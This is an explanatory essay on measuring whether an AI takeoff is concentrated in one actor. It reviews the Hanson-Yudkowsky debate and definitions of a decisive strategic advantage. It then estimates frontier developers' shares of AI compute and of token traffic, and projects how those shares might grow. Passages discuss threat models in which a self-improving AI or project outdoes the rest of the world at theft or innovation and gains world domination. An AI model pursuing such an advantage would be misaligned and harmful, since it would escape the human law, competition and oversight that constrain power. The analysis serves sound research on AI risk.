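# Measuring how concentrated an AI takeoff is in one actor

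## What would make an AI takeoff local?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is local if one initially small company or project comes to surpass the rest of the world combined in some decisive respect, and global if progress is spread across many developers and none gets far ahead. The difference affects who holds power afterwards, and whether the law, competition and politics that keep ordinary organisations in check could still restrain the leader.

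In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and he called the likely result an intelligence explosion. His argument allows for an explosion within one laboratory, where a machine improves itself, or across thousands of firms that sell one another better programs and chips.

### Locality, speed and abruptness

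Locality is how concentrated the growth in AI capability is in one actor. It is distinct from speed, which is how quickly total capability grows, and from abruptness, which is whether growth jumps away from its earlier trend or rises gradually. The economist Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, thinks the world economy may one day double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now. That would be extremely fast, yet Hanson expects the growth to be spread across a whole economy, not concentrated in one project. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a single system to pull ahead and thinks it would probably do so quickly, but he has also said that his argument would still hold if the process took two years.

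A takeoff can also be local without being abrupt. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* sorts scenarios by whether one project suddenly has much better AI than everyone else, and by whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. In the page's row for the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, one project gains the advantage without the sudden jump. A note on the page describes this combination as unstable because an actor with such an advantage could probably produce a jump soon afterwards.

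In practice, a fast takeoff may well also be a local one. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes takeoffs by what AI must improve in order to keep improving. If better software is enough, the main delay in each round of improvement is the roughly three months needed to train a new leading model, and power concentrates among the owners of the algorithms and AI chips. If AI must also design better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain leverage over the process. If robots must also build more chip factories, each round takes years and power spreads across the industrial base. Speed is therefore some evidence about locality, but the inference depends on a guess about the mechanism. A slow takeoff would still be local if one company also owned the factories.

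### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI takeoff would be local on a shared blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts ("foom" means the sudden rise of a self-improving AI). Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and enters other markets once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what could persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team followed much the same strategy in the 1960s. The team built the first computer mouse and a working hypertext system but displaced almost nobody. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools never redesigned the brains of the people using them, whereas an AI could redesign itself.

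In a post called "Setting the Stage", Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put the chance above 10%. Both figures cover a combination of claims (one system, a sudden change, and an AI that people write by hand instead of copying from a human brain), so they are not odds on locality alone. Hanson's estimate had changed little fifteen years later. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) put foom at much less than one percent, though the scenario he had in mind also required the AI's goals to change radically as it grew.

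Toward the end of the exchange, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much of an AI's power comes from its architecture, meaning its few most important design features, and how much comes from its content, meaning the many smaller things it has learned. Hanson pictured many developers following common standards and sharing content. He thought such a sector might grow very quickly as a whole, but found it hard to imagine one project zooming ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky replied that AI systems with different designs can barely exchange what they know, so each system's improvements, and the further gains that build on them, would stay within that system.

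Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much more capable an AI would have to become to take over the world. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough. The world has roughly ten billion people, so he reckoned that anything able to take it over must be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person, which requires 33 doublings. Yudkowsky did not accept that an AI had to make the whole gain by thinking better. He guessed that improving by two to six orders of magnitude past a critical point would bring it to molecular nanotechnology, and the rest of the gain could follow from there.

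One of Hanson's posts lists factors that affect how far ahead the winner of a technological race finishes. The gap is wider when a design depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks narrow it, and so does competitors' need for one another's inputs, because suppliers then share in the winner's gains. Yudkowsky largely agreed with the list but complained that Hanson should have titled the post "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

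### Hanson's definition of 2017

Nine years after the debate, Hanson spelled out what a local explosion would involve. It starts with one AI system and a small supporting team, whose resources and abilities are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, and the improved system helps it find several more. Hanson also allows for the system crossing some threshold beyond which greater size brings disproportionate gains. Everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less in the meantime. By the end, the system outdoes everybody else combined "at least at one key task". His two examples are theft, which means taking others' resources while guarding one's own, and innovation, which means getting better at a wide range of mental work. Superiority at the task then brings in resources until the system outweighs the rest of the world economy, with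 the whole process taking between hours and months.

The definition specifies a starting share, a final share and a duration. Let A be the actor's capacity at the key task and R the capacity of everybody else, so that the actor's share is A / (A + R). The actor is more effective than the rest combined when A is greater than R, which means its share is above one half. To get there, it must raise the ratio A / R while R is also growing. An actor that starts at a millionth of everyone else's capacity must double that ratio about twenty times to draw level. Doing this in six months takes one doubling every nine days, on top of matching the rest of the world's growth. An actor that starts with a tenth of the world total needs only a little more than three doublings, or one every two months. Starting from a millionth would therefore require the run of powerful insights that Hanson found so implausible,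 while starting from a tenth would require much less.

A single measurement of an actor's share therefore can't establish that a takeoff is local. A company with 60% of some quantity today may have had 1% last winter, or it may have had 80% for years and be losing ground. A 2% share is not reassuring if it was 0.02% a few months ago. The key task also matters. Holding most of the world's chatbot traffic would not satisfy Hanson's definition unless it somehow let the holder out-invent or overpower everyone else.

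The requirement to start tiny can also mislead. A company that already runs a sizeable fraction of the world's AI chips is not tiny by that measure, even if its share of the world economy is still small. If it went on to outweigh everybody else, Hanson's wording would not cover the event, but this would probably not reassure anyone worried about concentrated power. In a live debate in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over a looser formula. The motion, which *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) reproduces, held that first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control "a much larger fraction of their new world" than first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Hanson, who thinks first movers' gains have shrunk from one such transition to the next, opposed it. The motion covers final share and, loosely, speed, but does not require first movers to start small.

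A concentrated takeoff need not end with one ruler, because the strongest actor may not want to give anyone orders, as Yudkowsky insisted in 2008. A dispersed takeoff might still end with one ruler if a single competitor eventually beat the others or a government seized what many companies had built.

### What a measure has to settle

To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running the trained model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. Both use compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Extra compute for inference lets the same software run in more copies at once, which Davidson and colleagues liken to enlarging a pool of researchers. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often only parts of words, so the number of tokens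 processed roughly measures how much inference is happening. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, because better software gets more from the same chips. A frontier developer is an organisation that builds models at or near the best current capability.

Measuring locality requires choosing a quantity to measure, and in 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which to use. Hanson favoured something like economic product, as the simplest overall metric. Yudkowsky objected that production can miss what he thought mattered, the power to find good designs. He gave the example of a new breed of wolf that burns 10% more energy and hunts 20% better. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, the new wolves replace the old ones and the total number of wolves falls, even though each wolf hunts better. The choice is just as awkward with current data. According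 to Yadav (2026), in *Global AI*, frontier research, compute and investment have become increasingly concentrated in a handful of jurisdictions, while the layer of AI that people use directly has dispersed. An observer could therefore correctly report either trend, depending on the quantity measured.

The next choice is what to count as the actor. An AI laboratory may belong to a parent company that owns data centres, or it may rent them from an ally, so its share of compute depends on whose chips count as its own. RAND, the American research organisation, compares whole blocs in its work on "decisive economic advantage", its name for an early lead that compounds until rivals can no longer catch up. It tracks how advanced each bloc's AI is, how widely the bloc has deployed it, and how much hardware and capital the bloc has accumulated. Widening the unit from laboratory to parent to alliance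 can only raise the share. But the larger unit might not act as one in a crisis, and an alliance's share is poor evidence that any single project is in command.

Measuring an actor's share also requires choosing a world total. One company's chips will look like a large fraction of the chips built for AI but a much smaller fraction of all the world's computers. The total should include what rivals' AI systems can do, not just what unaided people can do. Otherwise, every strong AI system will look more dominant as AI improves, even when a dozen rivals are just as good. Hanson made a version of this point when he remarked that an AI trying to take over a world already full of emulated human minds would have many more opponents to beat, and stronger ones.

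An actor's share of a stock can also differ from its share of a flow. A stock is what an actor has at a given moment, such as its installed chips. A flow is what it gets or does over a period, such as the chips it buys in a year or the tokens it serves in a month. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles in a year, which is about the pace that Davidson and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenues. A newcomer that buys half of the chips made that year will end it with a quarter of the stock. Its share of the stock is a better guide to what it could do immediately, while its share of the flow is a better guide to how its position will change.

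Finally, a measure can capture either the leader's share of capacity at one time or how that share changes. If a leader and its rivals all double their capacity every three months, the leader's share stays the same, and the result is the fast global takeoff that Hanson expects. In a local takeoff, the ratio between the leader's capacity and everyone else's changes, and detecting that requires at least two measurements of the same quantity using the same definitions.

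None of the available measures captures Hanson's key task directly. The candidates are:

- Share of AI compute: the fraction of the world's AI processing power that one actor owns or controls.
- Share of tokens served: the fraction of all tokens that pass through one actor's models or machines.
- Share of AI cognitive labor: the fraction of the useful mental work that AI systems do, adjusted for its quality.
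- Share of economic output: what one actor produces, set against gross world product, the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year.
- Capability lead: the time a follower needs to reach the level the leader has now.
- Market concentration: an index such as the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared market shares, on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000.
- Dependence on others' inputs: how far the leader relies on chips, energy, money and other things that outsiders could withhold.

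## How much of the world's AI compute does one company control?

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than any other company, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, owned almost none, but it rented enough to use between 10 and 15% of all the AI compute then running, Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Either share could be used to measure control, since owners decide whom to rent their chips to and users decide what the chips do from day to day.

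### Counting the chips

Both numbers depend on an estimate of how many AI chips exist. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. Chip companies rarely publish exact counts, so the estimates rely mostly on revenue, estimated prices and the few shipment figures that companies have released. Most of the 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times that estimate. The count still includes chips that owners have since retired, but this matters little while sales grow so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock.

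A new chip can do several times the work of an old one, so the researchers convert every type into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. They compare speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format now widely used to run models. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. In an example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion, so a million of them count as about 660,000 H100e. By this measure, the world had bought roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025.

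Two fleets with equal H100e can do different amounts of work because chips don't always run at their peak speed. A chip that serves a model to many users, for example, may spend much of its time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI considers the conversion to H100e most accurate for training, where calculation is usually the bottleneck. For other work, the gap between H100e and actual capacity can be large. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6 times over the past year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A company with mostly new chips may therefore have a larger share of the world's inference capacity than its H100e share suggests.

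### Who owns them

Epoch AI can easily assign Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the total, are harder to assign because Nvidia doesn't publish a list of who bought what. It has told investors that around half of its data-centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and financial analysts have estimated each company's share of that half. Epoch AI reconciled the two sources and estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for 9% each, and Oracle for 7 to 8%.

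The researchers then corrected for bulk discounts. Suppose hyperscalers make up half of the market and pay 10% less per chip than everyone else. The average price is then 95% of the full price, so a hyperscaler's dollar buys about 1.06 times as many chips as the average dollar (0.95 / 0.90). The researchers also compared the results with what each company spends on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue at about 11% in 2024. If the share had stayed there, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI boom, so the researchers raised their estimate of the share.

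Google holds the most AI compute, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, with nearly 4 million of those H100 equivalents in its own TPUs. Epoch AI calculates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together held 71% of the world total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter reported the same finding as about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The five companies' share is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, but ownership became more concentrated in both versions.

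Chinese companies, even counted together as one actor, owned just over 5% of the total, less than Google or any other leading American hyperscaler. That figure excludes smuggled Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e. The upper estimate would more than double China's share. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page separately estimates from customs records that about 10% of the compute delivered since 2022 is in China.

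### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates chip use by the five frontier developers that probably have the most compute. A chip counts as used if the developer has it available for research, training or inference, even if it is idle at a given moment.

OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI starts with 1,900 megawatts and adjusts for rounding, possible error in the disclosure, and a 10% chance that the number includes cooling and other loads besides the computing equipment, which gives about 1,950 megawatts. Epoch AI then assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling about three months earlier, divides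 the power among the chip types according to how much each draws, and adds up the speeds. The result is 1.74 million H100e, or about 890 per megawatt.

Most of those inputs are uncertain, so the researchers use Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with each uncertain input drawn at random from a range of plausible values. The median is the middle result, and 90% of results fall between 1.25 and 2.19 million. The researchers also divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by likely rental prices and got 1.64 million. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, although for the end of 2024 the spending method gave a figure about a third higher than the power method.

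The main evidence for Anthropic is weaker. A leaked memo to OpenAI's investors put Anthropic's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but OpenAI, as a competitor, may have reason to misstate the figure. About half of Anthropic's chips were probably the less power-efficient Trainium2, so the researchers used 865 H100e per megawatt and estimated a total of 1.19 million H100e. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, possibly because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for each chip. A total far below a million is unlikely, because one Indiana campus that Amazon is widely reported to have built for Anthropic already held about 470,000 H100e.

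Estimating how much compute Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have requires guessing how their parent companies, Google and Meta, divide their chips. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. The researchers guess that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half, mainly because businesses reach Google's Gemini models through the cloud, and that DeepMind accounts for 57% of the other half. DeepMind's overall share is therefore 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%. Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation, which gives DeepMind 1.58 million. Meta also uses AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. The researchers assume that its AI laboratory gets 33 to 80% of the company's compute, with a median just over half, and they describe this input as "vibe-sy".

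The estimate for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest range because the company mostly used two data centres near Memphis whose chip counts SpaceX has largely disclosed. The launch announcement lists its compute as 615,000 H100 equivalents, while the documentation lists 635,000, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000.

### How many chips were running?

A developer's share also depends on the world total, and the figure of 20 million H100e includes chips that have been sold but aren't running yet. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, which then have to be shipped, installed and connected to power. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that it had cut this to weeks. If the typical delay is one quarter, the chips running at the end of December are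 those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. A delay of two quarters gives about 12 million. The delay makes this much difference because sales grew so fast that the world's stock of chips roughly tripled in a year.

The table divides the September medians by each of the three totals.

| Developer | Median, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of 20 million sold | Share of 16 million running | Share of 12 million running |
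|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | | 31% | 38% | 51% |

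The 51% in the last column is too high because the medians for Google's and Meta's laboratories assume a delay of about one quarter, and a longer delay would also mean that fewer of those companies' own chips were running. With a delay of two quarters, DeepMind's figure drops to about 1.3 million and Meta's to about 0.8 million, and the joint share falls to roughly 47%. That fits Epoch AI's judgement that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, to people running models whose weights anyone can download, and to work such as recommending videos, generating images and controlling robots.

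The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap almost completely, so these estimates can't show which developer used the most compute. They do show that no developer was close to using half of the world's AI compute. Even dividing the top of DeepMind's interval by the smallest world total gives only 21%. The more serious weakness is that the estimates are out of date. The newest full set describes December 2025, and the largest fleets have probably tripled or more since then.

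### Chips that two companies could claim

When a developer rents chips, Epoch AI counts them as owned by the cloud company and used by the developer, so shares of ownership and shares of use can't be added together. Renting can also raise a developer's share of use suddenly, without any new construction. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e, and part of its successor, for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone equals nearly half of the compute SpaceXAI had used five months earlier. Google, the largest owner, has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026. A developer could lose its rented share just as suddenly if the contract ends, and until then it depends on the chips' owner.

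Chips inside Google and Meta raise the opposite problem, since the parent company could move them to its laboratory without asking an outside owner. DeepMind's 10% share reflects how Google probably divided its chips in 2025. In an emergency, Google could try to give DeepMind all 3.4 million of its running H100e, or about 21% of a 16 million total. But Google has rented many of those chips to customers, including Anthropic, and taking them back would mean breaking contracts, so the realistic share is somewhere between 10% and 21%.

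A third party may also run a developer's models on its own machines. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, and OpenAI's power figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses for this. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, to about 2.2 million H100e, and its share of running compute from 11% to nearly 14%. Epoch AI excludes them because OpenAI didn't pay for them and received only a fifth of the revenue, under an arrangement that ended in April 2026. OpenAI probably couldn't have switched those chips to research either. Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon, Google or Microsoft serves its models, and records all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes those chips. They made up perhaps 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. Epoch AI's approach follows each company's accounts, so the two developers' shares don't measure quite the same thing.

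### Could the share keep growing?

OpenAI's compute rose from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million, so OpenAI's share of all chips sold rose from about 6% to about 9% that year. The ratio of its compute to everyone else's grew by a factor of about 1.55, and at that pace OpenAI would need a little over five more years to match the rest of the world combined. This is movement toward what Hanson calls a local explosion, but it is far slower than the hours to months in his definition.

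Epoch AI gives an illustrative scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their combined share grows by a third each year, so after t years it is 20% × (4/3)^t. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

| Year | Joint share at year's end | Part of the year's new compute that the two take | Growth in everyone else's compute |
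|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 36% | 40% | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 63% | 71% | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 84% | 95% | 1.3 times |

The formula gives 112% in the sixth year, so the trend has to break before then. But the early rows are close to an industry forecast. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in the August 2026 *Dylan Patel* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that the two companies were taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026. He expected 40 to 50% in 2027, citing contracts already signed, and thought they would control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. The comparison is only approximate because Patel counts gigawatts and Epoch AI counts H100e.

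Small changes in the growth rates have a large effect on the timing. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's stock slowed to that pace while the two companies kept quadrupling theirs each year, their share would double in about 18 months. If they only tripled theirs, doubling their share would take almost four years. The latest evidence on the companies' growth measures spending rather than compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4 times a year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's is growing 3 times a year. Compute should grow somewhat faster than spending because computing power keeps getting cheaper.

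Chip production is the hardest limit. Once the two companies take nearly every new chip, their compute can't grow faster than the world makes chips. Epoch AI estimates that for their compute to quadruple every year after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres each year. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. It could keep doubling for long only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster.

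Price could slow the trend sooner. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel put the usual cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. Almost anyone can earn more than that by renting chips and serving a freely downloadable model, so there are many other bidders. Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to take 70% or more of the new compute in 2028. They might manage it, since Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt, but only while their models stay well ahead of what others can offer. That advantage would shrink if regulation or their own safety rules kept their best models off the market. Google, Meta and Amazon might also refuse to sell so much of their capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's expansion and found that financing is unlikely to be the immediate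 constraint.

But OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, and a local takeoff requires one actor to outweigh the rest. If the two had equal compute, each would have 42% at the end of the fifth year. To pass half, one would also have to outgrow or absorb the other.

### Software and purpose

A company's share of chips doesn't reflect how well it uses them, so its share of effective compute can be very different. If OpenAI has 11% of running compute and its software gets twice as much out of each chip as everyone else's, its share of effective compute is 22 / (22 + 89), or about 20%. Its share would reach half if the advantage were about eightfold. Nobody outside the companies can measure this advantage well, because developers keep their best methods secret.

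There is some evidence that a huge lead in chips doesn't yet produce a matching lead in models. Patel estimates that the leading Chinese developers, apart from ByteDance, have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, while Anthropic will have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. Yet he thinks the Chinese developers' models are not that far behind. This may be partly because training a single model uses only a small share of a large developer's chips. He puts the main training run of Anthropic's Mythos model at under 200 megawatts for about two months. He estimates that a typical leading laboratory uses half of its compute for research experiments, a tenth for developing the models it will release, and 40% for inference.

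How a company divides its chips between research and customers affects locality. Research compute could help AI improve AI, while compute for customers brings in revenue and influence. A company could speed up its research by serving fewer customers, even if its share of the world's chips stayed the same. Patel expects the leading laboratories to do this.

The world total also includes chips that rank advertisements at Meta and chips that run small models for ordinary businesses, few of which are used to compete with OpenAI at the frontier. OpenAI had about 28% of the five leading developers' combined 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Counting only research compute could even change which developer ranks first. OpenAI devoted roughly 900,000 H100e to research and development at that time, about half of its fleet. Epoch AI tentatively estimates DeepMind's research compute at around a million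 H100e, based on Google's reported spending on shared AI research.

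## Who serves the world's AI tokens?

Token counts should track the work AI is actually doing more closely than chip counts do, because every token is something a language model has read or written. A chip in a data centre may be training a model, ranking advertisements or sitting unplugged. Token counts can also be much more current than chip estimates. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, updates its counts daily. Token counts leave out most of training, but they include the work an AI would do if it were helping to design its successor.

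### What companies publish

Google's models were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products in May 2026, according to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*. The monthly total had been about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion a year before that. Pichai didn't say how much of the total was text that people supplied, text that the models wrote, or hidden reasoning, which a model writes out for itself before it answers.

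A narrower count covers Google's own models when customers call them directly through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. It excludes other developers' models that run on Google's cloud, such as Anthropic's Claude. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, put this count at over 16 billion tokens a minute, and Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put it at about 22 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives nearly 32 billion for the third quarter, up from 7 billion a year earlier. In May, the API was handling 19 billion tokens a minute, roughly a quarter of Google's total. Most of the rest presumably came from Google's own products, such as Search and the Gemini chatbot.

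Google's staff also use its models. Pichai said that the company's internal AI developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March and more than three trillion a day in May. The May figure was equal to only about 3% of Google's overall total, but internal use had grown sixfold in roughly two months. Five more doublings would have brought it close to May's figure for all of Google's products. Internal use matters most directly for locality because it includes work on better AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company's heaviest internal user uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to TechNews' *奧特曼曝 OpenAI 內部 token 用量冠軍，每月消耗 1,000 億 token* (2026). That is an average of nearly 40,000 tokens a second, far more than anyone could read.

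The table converts these counts, and OpenRouter's, to a common period.

| Count | Date | What it covers | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2026 | Everything its models process, with no split between input, output and reasoning | about 105 trillion |
| Google, customer API | Third quarter of 2026 | Google's own models, through direct requests from customers | about 46 trillion |
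| Google, internal developer tools | May 2026 | Use by Google's staff | over 3 trillion |
| OpenAI, heaviest internal user | June 2026 | One person | about 0.003 trillion |
| OpenRouter | Late November 2026 | Prompts and replies, for all developers' models | about 36 trillion |

Adding the rows together would count some tokens twice, since a request that OpenRouter forwards to a Google model probably also appears in Google's API count. The table also doesn't show Google's share of the world's tokens. Calculating that share would require comparable totals for the same month from OpenAI, Microsoft, ByteDance, Alibaba and every other company that serves models on a large scale.

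### Shares on OpenRouter

OpenRouter handles requests for dozens of developers' models and counts them all the same way, so its data can be used to calculate shares of its token traffic. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, the counts include tokens in both prompts and replies but exclude requests that users keep private. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider had 19% of the tokens and every other provider had less than 16%, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Chinese developers' models had about 66%, and American developers' models had 33%.

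The leader's share has since grown. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, processed 41 trillion of OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October. That is about 24% for one model, so DeepSeek's total share was at least that high. Two DeepSeek models took first and second place in the week to 25 October, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and DeepSeek models still held both places four weeks later.

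The Chinese share is harder to update. For the October week, Chu gives 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for American ones, which leaves more than a third of the traffic unassigned. The Chinese share could have been anywhere from 50% to 89%, depending on who developed the remaining models. The national totals probably include only the highest-ranked models, which would explain why Chinese usage appeared to jump 51% in a week when OpenRouter's whole traffic rose by less than 4%. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 111.16 trillion out of 210 trillion for the week to 22 November, or 53%, but this too seems to count only the six Chinese models in the top nine. The 53% is best read as a minimum, so it doesn't show that the share fell from July's 66%.

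Individual models rise and fall in the rankings within weeks. Tencent's Hy4 preview was first in OpenRouter's ranking of 6 September, with 14.7 trillion tokens, but had dropped to fifth by early October. *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (陈, 2026) reports that Space Bunny Alpha, from an anonymous developer, reached nearly 14 trillion tokens less than a week after it appeared. Because customers can switch this easily, processing many tokens in one week gives a developer little lasting power.

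### What OpenRouter's traffic leaves out

OpenRouter processed 3.13 quadrillion tokens in the twelve months to November 2026, according to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Google reported processing slightly more than that in a single month.

The missing traffic also differs from what OpenRouter carries. A company that has settled on one developer can contract with it directly and has little need for a router. People who do use a router are more likely to compare prices and try new models, which favours cheap models and open-weight ones, whose internal numbers anyone can download. When Longpre, Akiki and colleagues looked for data on the use of open models for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), they decided against OpenRouter because its selection of models and its user base were limited, and because they thought its figures leaned towards models that lack an API elsewhere. They used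 downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face instead, although a download doesn't show how much anyone then uses the model.

Consumer apps are a large omission. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT received 50% of the prompts Americans sent to seven AI assistants in June 2026, down from 70% in January, and that Gemini received 30%. The estimates measure prompts rather than tokens, and Comscore didn't disclose its panel size or margin of error. Still, the two leading apps together received 80% of those prompts, while the two leading providers on OpenRouter had less than 35% of its tokens a month later.

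OpenRouter's data also exclude models that people run on their own machines and everything the laboratories do internally. Leaving out ChatGPT and direct contracts makes the big American developers look smaller, and leaving out privately run open-weight models probably does the same to Chinese developers, so the leader's measured share could be too high or too low.

Trends on OpenRouter can mislead as well. Its weekly traffic grew about 46-fold, from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026, while Google's API traffic grew four- to fivefold over roughly the same period. With so many new users, a change in a developer's share may reflect who joined OpenRouter rather than a change in the wider market. The rise in the open-weight share, from 31% to 78% on OpenRouter over the year, does appear elsewhere. *Open weight models process majority of AI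 tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the share reached 56% in August on a similar service run by the web-hosting company Vercel. But Vercel's customers are software developers too, so this is weak evidence about everyone else.

### Why tokens make a poor unit

Even a complete count would add together tokens that aren't comparable. Each developer has its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the same page may be 500 tokens for one model and 650 for another. A long-winded model also uses more tokens than a concise one for the same task. A small model's token usually costs less and achieves less than a large model's, so a measure of useful work has to adjust for quality.

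Agents working through long tasks inflate the count further. An agent calls its model at every step and typically resends everything that has happened so far. Suppose an agent starts with a 10,000-token file and writes 1,000 tokens at each of 100 steps. It writes 100,000 tokens in all, but it reads 10,000 at the first step, 11,000 at the second and 109,000 at the last, for a total of 5.95 million. More than 98% of the tokens are input, and nearly all of that is text the model has read before. With 200 steps, the agent would write twice as much but read 3.7 times as much.

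Real agents follow a similar pattern. Input made up 99% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter in October. OpenRouter estimates that in November agents accounted for 79% of all tokens on its platform but only 21% of requests. It infers which customers' programs are agents from how they behave.

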